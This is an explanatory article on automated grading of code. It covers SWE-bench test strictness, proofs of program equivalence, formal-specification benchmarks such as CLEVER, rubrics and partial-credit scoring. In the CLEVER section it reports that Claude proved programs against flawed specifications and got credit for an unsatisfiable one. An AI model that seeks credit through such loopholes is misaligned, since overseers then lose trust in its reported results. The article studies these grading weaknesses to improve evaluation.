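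These results differ from OpenAI's mainly because the samples were chosen differently. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and overly strict tests are one cause of such failures. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, and selected them neither for difficulty nor at random. Difficulty made a large difference in Aggarwal and Hu's results. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved, but only 5% of those that at least nine-tenths of the agents solved.

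OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted patches that the tests rejected but a maintainer would accept. A patch that failed an unfair test would not enter METR's count if it was also wrong, or if it worked but was too untidy to merge. METR's sample was also small. Even if it had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. If false rejects are that common, the gap between the tests and the maintainers is smaller than METR's main figure suggests.

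### Tests for one fix and tests for a class

Teachers' tests seem to accept wrong code more often than they reject right code. Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024), in *Automating Autograding*, studied 26 exercises from an introductory course at the University of Auckland. They ran about 26,000 student programs through the instructors' tests and through tests written by GPT-4, and examined the programs by hand when the two disagreed. The instructors' tests passed 1,260 wrong programs (nearly 15% of the wrong ones and 7% of all the programs they passed) and rejected no correct ones.

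More than half of these false accepts came from one exercise, in which students had to reverse the digits of a number. The instructors had not tested 0 or numbers ending in 0. Programming contest tests have similar gaps. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that 589 faulty programs by human contestants passed the official tests of AtCoder, a contest website.

GPT-4's tests for the Auckland exercises accepted only 23 wrong programs, but rejected 1,234 correct ones (7%). Almost all of the wrongly rejected programs were in two exercises where the tests used inputs that the instructions ruled out, such as a negative position in a piece of text. Ten more were in an exercise about palindromes, words that read the same backwards. The test checked that the original word was unchanged as well as checking the answer, so it rejected programs that had reversed the word while checking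 it.

Both error rates in the study could be too low. Alkafaween and colleagues assumed that a grade was right if the two sets of tests agreed, so they could not detect mistakes that both sets made. They also left out 1,051 programs because of ambiguous instructions or unpredictable behaviour.

Still, there is good reason to expect instructors' tests to reject fewer correct programs than SWE-bench's tests do. An instructor writes the instructions and the tests together, for grading, and can tell students what to call their functions. The tests are then run on hundreds of different programs, and a student whose correct program fails can complain.

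Developers write tests to confirm that their own fix works and to catch later changes that break it. They already know the name of the new function and the wording of the error message, so it's natural to use both in a test. They also have little reason to test for mistakes that their fix doesn't contain. SWE-bench checks these tests by running them on the old code and the developers' fix, which doesn't show whether the tests will accept other correct patches from agents and reject wrong ones.

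Developers may also edit tests for reasons that have little to do with the new feature. The February 2026 blog post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In one task, people should be able to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks this case. The post's author suspects that the developers had only adapted old tests to fit the new code. In another task, the project had a bug at the time, and its tests required the buggy result. The condition "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" had to be false, so an agent that implemented it correctly would fail.

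### Repairing the tasks

One remedy for overly strict tests is to keep them and add the missing details to the task description. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports trying this on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Its audit counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an actual alternative fix. Each repair had to state the missing requirement without giving away the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the audit again. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded.

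Language models can also write new tests, but these can reject many correct programs. In experiments on HumanEval+, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model-written test suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Discarding every suite that failed a program known to be correct cut this to 5% or less, but left fewer usable suites.

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, but did not name a replacement. DeepSWE's tasks and tests are original, yet it had the highest share of false accepts of the three benchmarks in Yao and colleagues' table.

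Aggarwal and Hu describe a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Its creators collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and corrected 102 of them, including 75 with overly narrow tests. Many more tasks probably need fixing, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges also flagged 31% of the tasks outside those 75.

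## Checking a program against a reference solution or a formal specification

Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. A grader can instead compare the submission's code with a reference solution, or try to prove that the submission gives the right result for every input.

### Comparing the code itself

The simplest method compares the text of the two programs. Take submission A, the correct program for finding the second-largest distinct value, as the reference solution. B is the same program without the step that removes duplicates. Now suppose another student submits D:

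```
def second_largest(values):
    top = max(values)
    return max(v for v in values if v != top)
```

D finds the largest value, ignores every copy of it and returns the largest value left, which is correct. But A has 21 names, numbers and symbols, and B has 18 of them in the same order while D has only 11, so any pass mark low enough for D to pass will also let B pass.

Other measures compare syntax trees or data flow instead of wording. A syntax tree shows which operations a program contains and how they are nested, so a comparison of trees can ignore spacing and variable names. B's tree lacks one function call that A's has, while D's has a different shape. Data flow describes which values a program uses to compute which others. A and B both pass the list through a chain of steps, but D uses the original list twice. B is therefore closer to A than D is on these measures too, although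 B is wrong and D is right.

Adding reference solutions helps only if one of them resembles the submission. Comparing code is more useful for suggesting repairs, since it can show where a wrong program differs from a correct one.

### Proving that two programs agree

*Proving and Disproving Equivalence of Functional Programming Assignments* (Milovančević and Kunčak, 2023) describes a system that tries to prove that a student's program gives the same result as a reference solution on every input. If the system finds an input on which the two differ, it reports that input as a counterexample. Random testing against a reference solution can also find counterexamples, but it can't show that there are none.

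In one assignment, students had to add whole numbers written as chains with one link per unit. Several students converted the chains to the computer's ordinary integers, added those and converted the result back. This fails when a number reaches 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion), which is too large for the integer type. No realistic test uses a chain that long, and TestML, a tool that searches for errors in student programs, classed one of these programs as correct. The new system reports a possible overflow. For a similar program that adds binary numbers, it found a counterexample with 35 digits.

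The system handles functional programs, which compute results without changing stored data and usually repeat steps through recursion, in which a function calls itself. Suppose the task is to check whether a list is in non-decreasing order. The reference solution uses a helper function that keeps track of the previous item. One student's program has no helper, but returns false if the first item is larger than the second and otherwise calls itself on the rest of the list.

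The system uses induction to prove that these programs agree. Both return true for an empty list. For a longer list, the system assumes that they agree on the list without its first item, and tries to show that they then agree on the whole list. It turns this step into a logical formula for a solver, which looks for values that would make the answers differ. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the programs agree on lists of every length.

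Another student's program allowed equal neighbours at the start of the list but not later. It accepted [0, 0] and rejected [0, 0, 0], which the system reported as a counterexample. A third student's program was correct, but the system ran out of time comparing it with the reference solution. The system then proved that this program agreed with the one without a helper, which it had already proved correct. Every program that passes can thus serve as a new reference solution.

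Longer programs have several helper functions, and the system has to work out which ones correspond. It pairs functions that take and return the same types of data, tries their inputs in different orders, and discards pairs that disagree on known counterexamples. It still has to prove that a remaining pair is equivalent, so a coincidental match can't lead to a wrong grade.

To save time, the system compares each submission with only three reference solutions per round. For 216 programs that find the maximum of a list, it needed 920 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would have taken more than 23,000.

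### When the prover finds no answer

Milovančević and Kunčak tried the system on 4,662 programs from 15 assignments in a programming languages course. The system first has to prove that a program always finishes, because its induction is unreliable for programs that run forever. It could rarely prove this for two of the assignments, so they left those out. They also added hints by hand to some of the other programs.

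The system reached a verdict on 3,292 of the remaining 3,808 programs (86%), or 71% of the original collection. A poster by Milovančević and Kunčak gives a 96% success rate for programs with a single function. With four different reference solutions, the system reached a verdict on 93% of the programs for adding chains, but with one it did so for only 41%.

If the system finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it labels the program "unknown" and tries again, using any submissions newly proved correct as references. When a round resolves no more programs, it leaves the rest for the teacher to inspect. Longer time limits did not help. Some programs had a helper function with no counterpart in any reference solution, such as one that reverses a list, and others needed an extra mathematical fact that the system could not supply. A later prover, AutoProof, finds such facts automatically and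 solved 38 more problems in a standard collection than earlier tools, according to *Proving Functional Program Equivalence via Directed Lemma Synthesis* (2024).

A grader shouldn't treat "unknown" as a fail. The system found counterexamples for 414 of 420 incorrect programs, but proved only 2,878 of 3,361 correct ones. If a teacher failed every unsettled program, 14% of the correct programs would get the wrong grade. Passing them all would let through only six of the programs counted as incorrect. The true number could be higher, because the tests used to classify the programs can miss the overflow mistake.

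Even a proof that a program matches the reference solution is only as reliable as that solution. For an assignment about making change with coins, the supplied solution ran forever on some inputs until the researchers changed it. The reference solution for finding the maximum of a list returns −1 when the list is empty, so the system would mark a program that returns 0 instead as incorrect, even if the instructions never mentioned empty lists.

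### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

A formal specification describes the required behaviour in logic, without a reference solution. A precondition is what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition is what must be true of its output. For a program that finds the second-largest value in a list, the precondition could be that the list has at least two distinct values. The list [4, 4] would violate this precondition, so the program could do anything with it.

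The main danger is that the postcondition asks for too little. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" seems reasonable, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Here are some attempts to repair the specification, with the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Postcondition | Wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It is in order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
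| It is in order, as long as the input, and has the same distinct values | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is in order, and every value appears as often as in the input | None |

The last version requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. One program that provably meets it starts with an empty list and inserts the input's items one at a time, each in its proper place. The empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the inserted value. By induction, the final list is in order and contains every value as many times as the input does.

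A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of a machine-checked proof. Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, has such a checker. Lean lets users write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a grader must also make sure that no placeholders remain. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models well, because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

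### Benchmarks for verified code

In two benchmarks from 2025, models write a program in Lean, a specification for it and a proof that the program meets the specification. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) grades the model's specification mostly with tests, because its automatic prover can rarely prove or disprove that the specification matches a reference. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires a proof that the two specifications match.

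CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each one, a model reads a prose description and writes a formal specification. It must then prove that this specification is equivalent to one written by a person, which it had not seen when writing its own. Finally, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification. In the original experiments, the best systems completed all these steps for only one problem.

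Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer models working as agents:

| Model | Completed every step (of 161) | Proved its program correct (of 78 with sound specifications) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35 | 53 |

The agents had better tools and more time than the original systems, so the models do not account for all the improvement. Sosso and colleagues also gave several systems the specifications and programs from the sound parts of CLEVER and VERINA and had them write only the proofs. Agents based on Claude did best on both.

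The scores in the middle column would have been higher if CLEVER's specifications had been correct. Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if". For example, a specification meant to read "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest value" might instead read "the list is not empty and the result is its largest value". The second version is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification.

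Other specifications had postconditions that were too weak. Thakur and colleagues had tried to avoid specifications that trivial programs could satisfy, but other researchers found 16 that were too weak. Agents can complete proofs without exposing such mistakes; Claude, for example, proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications.

Requiring a match with one human specification causes further false rejects. In 13 problems, the human specification was sound, but the description also allowed another reading, often about unusual inputs. The requirement can also cause false accepts. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude got credit for an unsatisfiable specification this way.

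When Claude was allowed to prove its programs correct against its own specifications, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems that could be completed. That figure includes only specifications that Claude judged to be reasonable readings of the problem description. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements and found them reliable, but CLEVER's creators did not review them.

### Proofs about existing software

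CLEVER's programs are single short functions. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced machine-checked proofs for much larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal statements. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them.

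According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without crashing, failing an assertion or committing a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory reserved for its data. The proofs apply to a single-threaded program that runs on a RISC-V processor, contains all the library code it needs and has a fixed amount of memory. They also assume that Linux behaves as Anthropic's model of it does.

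These proofs cover far more inputs than fuzzing could try, but they do not show that the libraries do their jobs correctly. An image library that turned every picture black without crashing could still pass. The proofs also do not cover other ways of using the libraries, programs with several threads, or faulty hardware. Some apply only to versions of the libraries that Claude had repaired. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

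Claude also proved some properties beyond the absence of crashes. For example, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, conforms to the published standard for its compressed data format.

### Whether the specification is right

A proof rules out false accepts caused by untested inputs. But wrong programs will still pass if the specification is too weak, and correct programs will still fail if it is too strict. The main question for the grader is then whether the specification describes what people wanted, which the proof checker can't determine.

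People can test a specification much as they test a program. A good specification for sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] as the result for [3, 1, 3] and reject all the wrong outputs in the table above. Sosso and colleagues recommend this kind of testing. They also recommend proving that at least one program meets each specification, which would catch any that are impossible to meet.

Anthropic's project included a similar check. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To see how well the interpreter matched real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and the standard interpreter. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

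Python already has a working interpreter to compare against, but a newly requested feature usually has no existing implementation. To grade a SWE-bench patch by proof, someone would first have to turn a short issue into a formal specification, making the same choices about unstated details that cause trouble in SWE-bench's tests.

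## Writing a rubric and awarding partial credit

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each and a rule for combining them. A grader can use it to give credit to a program that does not run, and to assess how the code is written as well as what it does. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists three essential features of a rubric: the criteria, definitions of quality and a scoring strategy. A machine needs all of this in writing, while a teacher who grades alone can keep some of it in mind.

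### Choosing the criteria

A holistic rubric gives one overall score. *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions* (Chen, Azad and colleagues, 2020) presents one, scored from 0 to 6, for exercises in which students describe what a piece of code does. If the code subtracts *y* from every number in the list *x*, the answer "Decreases every value in x by y" gets 6. An answer that the code sets every number to −*y* gets 2, because the student has noticed that the code does the same thing to every number but has misidentified the operation.

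This score combines the answer's correctness, its clarity and how well it describes the code's purpose rather than its individual lines. Chen and colleagues considered scoring these separately but decided that this would take too long and would record distinctions that didn't matter much, such as whether a badly wrong answer was also ambiguous.

An analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, so students can see where they lost marks. It also lets a teacher have software check some criteria and a person or language model check the rest. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies that found rubrics can make grading more reliable if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training for the graders.

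Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the task. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka et al., 2025) compares rubrics written for particular questions with general ones. One of the general rubrics gives 10 points for format, 15 for speed, 15 for memory use, 30 for correctness in ordinary cases and 30 for correctness in unusual ones. A teacher can use it for any assignment, but the grader has to work out what the unusual cases are. For the task of finding the second-largest distinct value, a question-specific rubric could include the criterion "ignores repeated copies of the largest value", which leaves much less to interpretation. However, the teacher has to write a new rubric for every assignment.

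In Pathak and colleagues' question-specific rubrics, each criterion is a step in the solution, and a student gets either all or none of the marks for it. Binary criteria like these work best if each one tests a single property. If a criterion is "reads each line and splits it into fields", and a student's program reads the lines but doesn't split them, neither yes nor no is a good answer. With two separate criteria, the grader can give the marks for reading the lines and withhold the marks for splitting them.

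Pathak and colleagues had a language model apply these rubrics. In one version of their system, the model returns a mark and a comment in a fixed format for every criterion. An ordinary program then adds up the marks, because language models are unreliable at arithmetic.

### Allowing for different solutions

A rubric made of steps can penalise students who solve the problem another way. One of Pathak and colleagues' tasks is to check whether two words are anagrams, meaning that they contain the same letters in a different order. Their rubric has a separate branch for each of three approaches:

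| Approach | Steps | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| One table of letter counts | Create the table; add 1 for each letter of the first word; subtract 1 for each letter of the second; check that every count is zero | 1 each |
| Two tables | Create the tables; count the letters of the first word; count the letters of the second; compare the tables | 1 each |
| Sorting | Sort the letters of both words; check that the results are the same | 2 each |

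Every branch is worth four marks. A language model first identifies the approach the student used and gives its confidence in that choice. It then grades the program by the steps in the branch for that approach. If it chooses the wrong branch, the student can lose marks for leaving out steps that the program didn't need.

A correct program may also fit none of the branches. For example, it could go through the first word and cross out each of its letters in the second. The teacher could add a fourth branch, or give full marks to any program that passes a strong test suite and use the rubric only for those that fail.

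A grader using the rubric can also give too many marks to a wrong program. Pathak and colleagues print a student's program that uses one table but adds and subtracts letters in the same loop, which runs once for each letter of the first word. The program first checks that the words have the same length. Without that check, it would accept "act" and "acts" as anagrams because it would never reach the final "s". The rubric doesn't include a length check, since a program with two separate loops doesn't need one. A grader who quickly ticked off the four steps could therefore give full marks to a version without the check.

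### Checking how the code is written

Some criteria concern the structure of the code. *AI-based automated grading of source code of introductory programming assignments* gives the examples "Use iteration, not recursion" and "do not use additional arrays". Tests can't enforce the first rule, because a loop and a recursive function can return the same results. Software can instead search the program's syntax tree for a function that calls itself. It should also look for two functions that call each other, since that is also recursion.

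Such a check can easily be too simple. The English exam board AQA (2023) allows teachers to give marks for a program's design even if the code has major errors, but only for a genuine attempt at the task. In its example, an empty loop around an empty "if" statement earns nothing. An automatic grader that only checked for a loop and a condition would award both marks.

Broader qualities are harder to reduce to fixed rules. *An Automatic Grading System for a High School-level Computational Thinking Course* (Tisha, Oregon and colleagues, 2022) describes an assignment in which students write code to draw a clock. Most students drew all sixty minute marks individually. Others drew a few and rotated copies around the face, which the teachers wanted to encourage. Both methods can produce identical pictures, so the grader has to examine the code.

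Programs that rotated copies were usually shorter, so Tisha and colleagues first tried limiting the number of lines. This failed because some students kept repetitive code short by putting all the calculations into the drawing commands, while some good programs were longer because they used more variables. The researchers then counted 14 features of each program, including operators, comments and variables with meaningful names, and trained classifiers on programs that two people had labelled "elegant" or "non-elegant".

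### Training a grader on invented mistakes

That approach needs hundreds of labelled programs for each assignment. In *Zero Shot Learning for Code Education* (2018), Wu, Mosse and colleagues looked for a way to grade the first student who attempts a new exercise. They worked with Code.org, a website where beginners build programs by joining blocks of code, and used about 1.6 million submissions to eight exercises on drawing shapes. Even after a million students, a new student had a 15% chance of submitting a program that nobody had written before.

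Labelling these programs by hand would take too long. Seven teaching assistants marked which of 20 misconceptions, such as repeating code instead of using a loop, each of about 800 programs showed. They needed 117 seconds per program, so the whole collection would take almost 10,000 hours.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, called rubric sampling, starts with the mistakes. A teacher lists the choices that a student might make, the code that results from each choice, and how likely it is. This list is a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for generating programs at random. Here is a much simplified grammar for drawing a triangle with equal sides, with made-up probabilities:

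| Choice | Code | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to draw three sides | Loop that runs three times | 0.8 | None |
| | The same code written three times | 0.2 | Doesn't use a loop |
| How far to turn at a corner | 120 degrees | 0.7 | None |
| | 60 degrees | 0.3 | Confuses the turn with the triangle's angle |

To generate a program, the computer picks one option for each choice. It produces a program with both mistakes 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3) and a correct program with a loop 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The options picked determine the labels, so every program is labeled correctly. The number of possible programs grows quickly as the teacher adds choices. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations.

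Wu and colleagues generated a million labelled programs this way and trained a neural network to predict the labels from the code. The network could look for the same mistakes in real students' programs, including ones that did not compile.

Writing a grammar took about 19 minutes. Wu and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported mistakes that are real with the share of real mistakes that the system reports. A perfect score is 1. On the first exercise, the average score was 0.69 with a professor's grammar and 0.63 with an undergraduate's, compared with 0.29 for the baseline methods.

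The best version also learned from real programs without labels. Wu and colleagues estimated that 93.7% of its feedback across the eight exercises would be correct, compared with 86.0% for a system that looked only at what the program drew and 96.2% for a human expert. All three look better than they are because most programs show few of the 20 misconceptions, so "no mistake" is usually the right answer. The percentages are also projections from the first and last exercises, the only ones with human labels.

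Choosing the probabilities at random lowered the F1 score on the first exercise by 0.26. Teachers may not know how common each mistake is, so Wu and colleagues also had the computer try different probabilities and keep those that produced programs with frequencies similar to those in students' submissions. This recovered almost all the loss, but it requires some student submissions first.

Rubric sampling is harder to use for ordinary programming languages. In Python, students choose their own names for variables and functions and must use each name consistently. The rules in Wu and colleagues' grammars apply regardless of the surrounding code, so a grammar that kept names consistent would be enormous. Wu and colleagues expected the method to struggle with typical university assignments.

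### Turning results into a score

After a grader has checked which tests or criteria a submission meets, it needs a rule for giving partial credit. A common rule is to award credit in proportion to the share of tests passed. In *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises*, Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020) show how much this share can depend on the choice of tests. Their example is a faulty absolute-value program, which should turn −42 into 42 but returns every number unchanged. It fails only the tests that use negative numbers, so its credit depends on how many of those the grader includes.

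| Test inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| 42 | 100% |
| −42 | 0% |
| 42 and −42 | 50% |
| 42, −42 and 0 | 67% |
| 42, −42 and −10 | 33% |

Clegg and colleagues then planted single faults in nine pieces of Java code and graded the results with thousands of different test suites. On average, a fault lowered the score by 3.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation between suites was 2.9 points. The choice of tests therefore affected the score almost as much as the fault itself. Scores varied more between small suites. For one piece of code, the standard deviation was about 9.5 points with 10 tests and 2.6 with 100.

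An all-or-nothing rule avoids these fluctuations as long as at least one test detects the fault. The absolute-value program gets zero from every suite that contains a negative number. But a program that crashes on every input also gets zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a student who is nearly finished from one who has barely started.

A compromise is to group the tests and give credit for a group only if the program passes every test in it. Suppose the absolute-value task has one group for negative numbers and another for the rest, each worth half the marks. The faulty program then gets 50% from all three of the larger suites in the table. The teacher still has to decide what each group is worth, but adding another test with a negative number no longer changes the score by accident.

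Grouping tests can also stop a program from earning marks by guessing. A program that calls every pair of words anagrams will pass half the tests if half the pairs are anagrams. If each group contains both kinds of pair, the program earns no marks.

A more general rule is the weighted share of criteria that the submission meets:

*S* = Σ(*w* · *s*) / Σ*w*

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, *s* is the submission's score on it from 0 to 1, and Σ means the sum over all criteria. If every criterion is a test with the same weight, *S* is the share of tests passed. If every criterion is a group of tests, *S* is the score for grouped tests.

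Adding scores in this way lets good work on one criterion make up for bad work on another. Web-CAT, the system that grades students on their own tests, instead multiplies three scores: the share of those tests that the program passes, the share of the code that the tests cover, and a measure of whether the tests agree with the assignment. In the Java and C++ versions, this measure relies on hidden tests written by the instructor.

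Suppose a program passes all of a student's tests, and the tests agree with the assignment but cover only half the code. The three scores average 83%, but Web-CAT multiplies them, so the composite is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 50%. A student who writes no tests therefore can't make up for it elsewhere. However, small weaknesses in several areas also lower the composite sharply, and three scores of 80% give only 51%.

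### When one mistake costs many marks

The share of tests passed can also be a poor guide to how much of the program is right. Fan, Tan and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Concept-Based Automated Grading of CS-1 Programming Assignments*, give the example of a function that should remove repeated items from a list. One student's program uses the right method, adding each item to a new list if it isn't there already, but has two mistakes. It starts the new list with the first item of the old one, so it crashes on an empty list. The return statement is also inside the loop, so the function stops as soon as it has added one item.

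The program failed all four tests. A tutor gave it 80 out of 100.

Fan and colleagues built a tool called ConceptGrader to produce scores closer to the tutor's. It converts the student's program and a reference solution into graphs. Each node is a step described in general terms, such as "insert *i* into the list", and each connecting line, or edge, shows which step can follow another. Different ways of adding an item to a list become the same step. The tool then calculates

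score = 100 × ½ (matching nodes / reference nodes + matching edges / reference edges).

The reference solution for this task has five nodes and six edges. The student's program matches four nodes fully and gets half credit for the fifth, because it creates a new list but puts the wrong thing in it. It matches five edges and misses the sixth because it returns the result at the wrong point. The score is 100 × ½ (4.5/5 + 5/6), or about 87.

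Correcting one mistake at a time shows how differently the two rules treat them:

| Mistakes in the program | Tests passed | Concept-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 of 4 | 87 |
| Wrong start of the new list | 3 of 4 | 95 |
| Return inside the loop | 0 of 4 | 92 |

The misplaced return is enough to make the student's program fail all four tests. For an empty list, the loop never runs and the function returns nothing instead of an empty list.

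Describing steps in general terms can hide mistakes. A program that adds an item only if it is already in the new list would produce the same graph as the correct program but always return an empty list. ConceptGrader therefore runs a tool that tries to repair the student's program. If the repair changes a step, ConceptGrader compares that step with the reference solution in more detail.

Fan and colleagues tested ConceptGrader on 1,540 incorrect programs from five assignments. At least two experienced teaching assistants graded each program. ConceptGrader's scores differed from theirs by 23 points on average, while scores based on the share of tests passed differed by 33. In a separate survey about ten programs, 16 tutors rated the quality of ConceptGrader's marks 3.7 out of 5 on average, and the quality of the test-based marks 1.3.

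ConceptGrader's average error of 23 points is still too large for it to set final marks by itself. Tests were also more accurate than ConceptGrader for programs that failed fewer than half of them. ConceptGrader did best on programs that failed more than half their tests, which made up more than half of the programs in the study. Test scores for these programs can be close to zero whether the student made a small slip or a hopeless attempt.

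The method also depends on suitable reference solutions. ConceptGrader normally compared each program with five, most of them written by other students, and kept the highest score. With only the instructor's solution, its average error rose to 35 points, slightly higher than the error from grading with tests. A tutoring system described in *Software Engineering Educational Experience in Building an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2023) uses this kind of grading to prepare a report for the tutor.

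Exam boards have simpler rules against deducting marks repeatedly for the same mistake. In the United States, College Board's *AP Computer Science A 2024 Scoring Guidelines* (2024) allow graders to apply a given penalty only once per question, even if the error occurs several times. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2023) for A-level computer science uses the abbreviation DPT for "Don't penalise twice". For code in the GCSE, an exam that students usually take at 16, AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2023) tells examiners to award later marks as if the error had not been repeated, provided the answer is still understandable.

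An automatic grader can do something similar when one part of a program depends on another. If a student's function for reading a file is broken, tests of the function that sorts the data will fail too. The teacher can instead give the sorting function correct data from the reference solution, so the student loses marks only for the broken file-reading function.

### Criteria that a program must meet

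Some failures should outweigh everything else. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to five criteria for a login function: it accepts the right password, rejects a wrong one, responds quickly, records the time, and has clear variable names. A function that accepts every password can still score 80% by meeting the other four criteria.

The teacher could give "rejects a wrong password" a larger weight, *w*, and leave the other four criteria at 1. The function that accepts every password would then score 4/(4 + *w*), which is below a pass mark of 50% only if *w* is more than 4. But then a function that rejects every password and meets none of the other criteria would pass, because its score of *w*/(4 + *w*) is more than 50%.

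Raising the pass mark can avoid this result. With a pass mark of 80% and a weight of 2, neither function passes. But a function that handles passwords correctly and misses two of the minor criteria gets 67%, the same as one that accepts every password.

A better solution is to make the criterion a gate. The grader sets *G* to 1 if the submission meets every must-have criterion and to 0 otherwise, and calculates

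*S* = *G* · Σ(*w* · *s*) / Σ*w*.

The function that accepts every password now gets zero, whatever other weights the teacher chooses. Web-CAT multiplies its three scores, so a zero in any of them also makes the total zero. The right gates depend on what the score is for. For example, a gate that requires the program to compile gives no credit to a beginner whose otherwise good solution has one compile error.

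### A program with no working output and 8 marks out of 9

Pathak and colleagues give an example from a university Java exam. Students had to write a function that takes a file name, reads data about cricket players from the file and returns a list of players. The rubric gives one mark for each of nine steps: create an empty list, open the specified file, skip the line of column names, read to the end, split each line into fields, create a player, add the player to the list, close the file and return the list.

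Two parts of one student's answer matter here, in slightly simplified form:

```
List<Player> players = new List<Player>();
Scanner sc = new Scanner(new FileInputStream("InputCricketData.csv"));
```

The first line tries to create a `List`. In Java, `List` is an interface, which states what operations a list must offer but doesn't fully implement them. The student needed a class that implements it, such as `ArrayList`. The compiler rejects the line, so the program can't run and would get zero from any test suite.

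The two human graders deducted the mark for creating the list and gave the student the other eight. The score seems a fair measure of how well the student knows the steps for reading a file. Replacing `new List` with `new ArrayList` would correct the line.

But the second line contains another mistake, for which the student lost no marks. The function ignores the file name it receives and always opens `InputCricketData.csv`. The rubric requires the "specified file", so a grader who read it literally would also deduct the second mark, giving 7 out of 9. The graders may have overlooked this or decided that it didn't matter in an exam that supplied a file with that name.

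Tests could miss the mistake too. If someone corrected the first line and the tests used only `InputCricketData.csv`, the function could pass them all. A test with a different file would expose the mistake, because the function would return players from `InputCricketData.csv` or crash if that file was missing.

In Pathak and colleagues' automated system, the language model grades only the logic, and a separate part of the system deducts marks for errors reported by the compiler, like the one in the first line. With five marks available and a penalty of half a mark per error, five errors would leave a student with 2.5. For the file-reading function, the model should then give the mark for the list step, and the student would lose half a mark for the compiler error. If the model also deducted a mark, as the human graders did, the student would be penalized twice for the same mistake. Counting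 compiler errors can also penalize one mistake too heavily, since a single missing bracket may produce several messages.

### What a part score means

A student's partial credit is mainly evidence of what they understand. The answer to the file-reading question suggests that the student can plan the task but doesn't know the difference between an interface and a class. The separate marks show this more clearly than the total, because another student could also get 8 out of 9 by forgetting to close the file.

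Separate results can also show progress over time that a single score for each exercise would hide. Wu and colleagues used their system to follow students through all eight Code.org exercises and found that mistakes in geometry disappeared faster than mistakes with loops. By the last exercise, few students had trouble with geometry, but a fair number still struggled with loops, which the exercises were meant to teach.

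Even a detailed score doesn't prove what a student was thinking. The return statement inside the loop could be a typing slip in the indentation or a sign that the student doesn't understand when a loop ends. ConceptGrader would give 92 in both cases. A teacher could find out which it was by asking the student to explain the program or fix it.

Someone who wants to use the code needs to know how much work is left, and the share of criteria met is a poor estimate of that. The file-reading function needs two small corrections. If it met all nine criteria, but the teacher added a tenth requiring it to handle files too large to fit in the computer's memory, it would score 90%. Yet it would need a different design, because it puts every player in one list before returning anything.

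A coding agent's patch that passes nine of ten tests may need only one more line, or its whole approach may be incompatible with the tenth test. The size of the smallest repair that makes the patch work is a more direct estimate of how close it is to correct than the share of tests it passes, although a small repair can take longer to find than to type. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, maintainers judged how close each patch was to being ready to merge.

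## How consistently people and language models apply a rubric to student code

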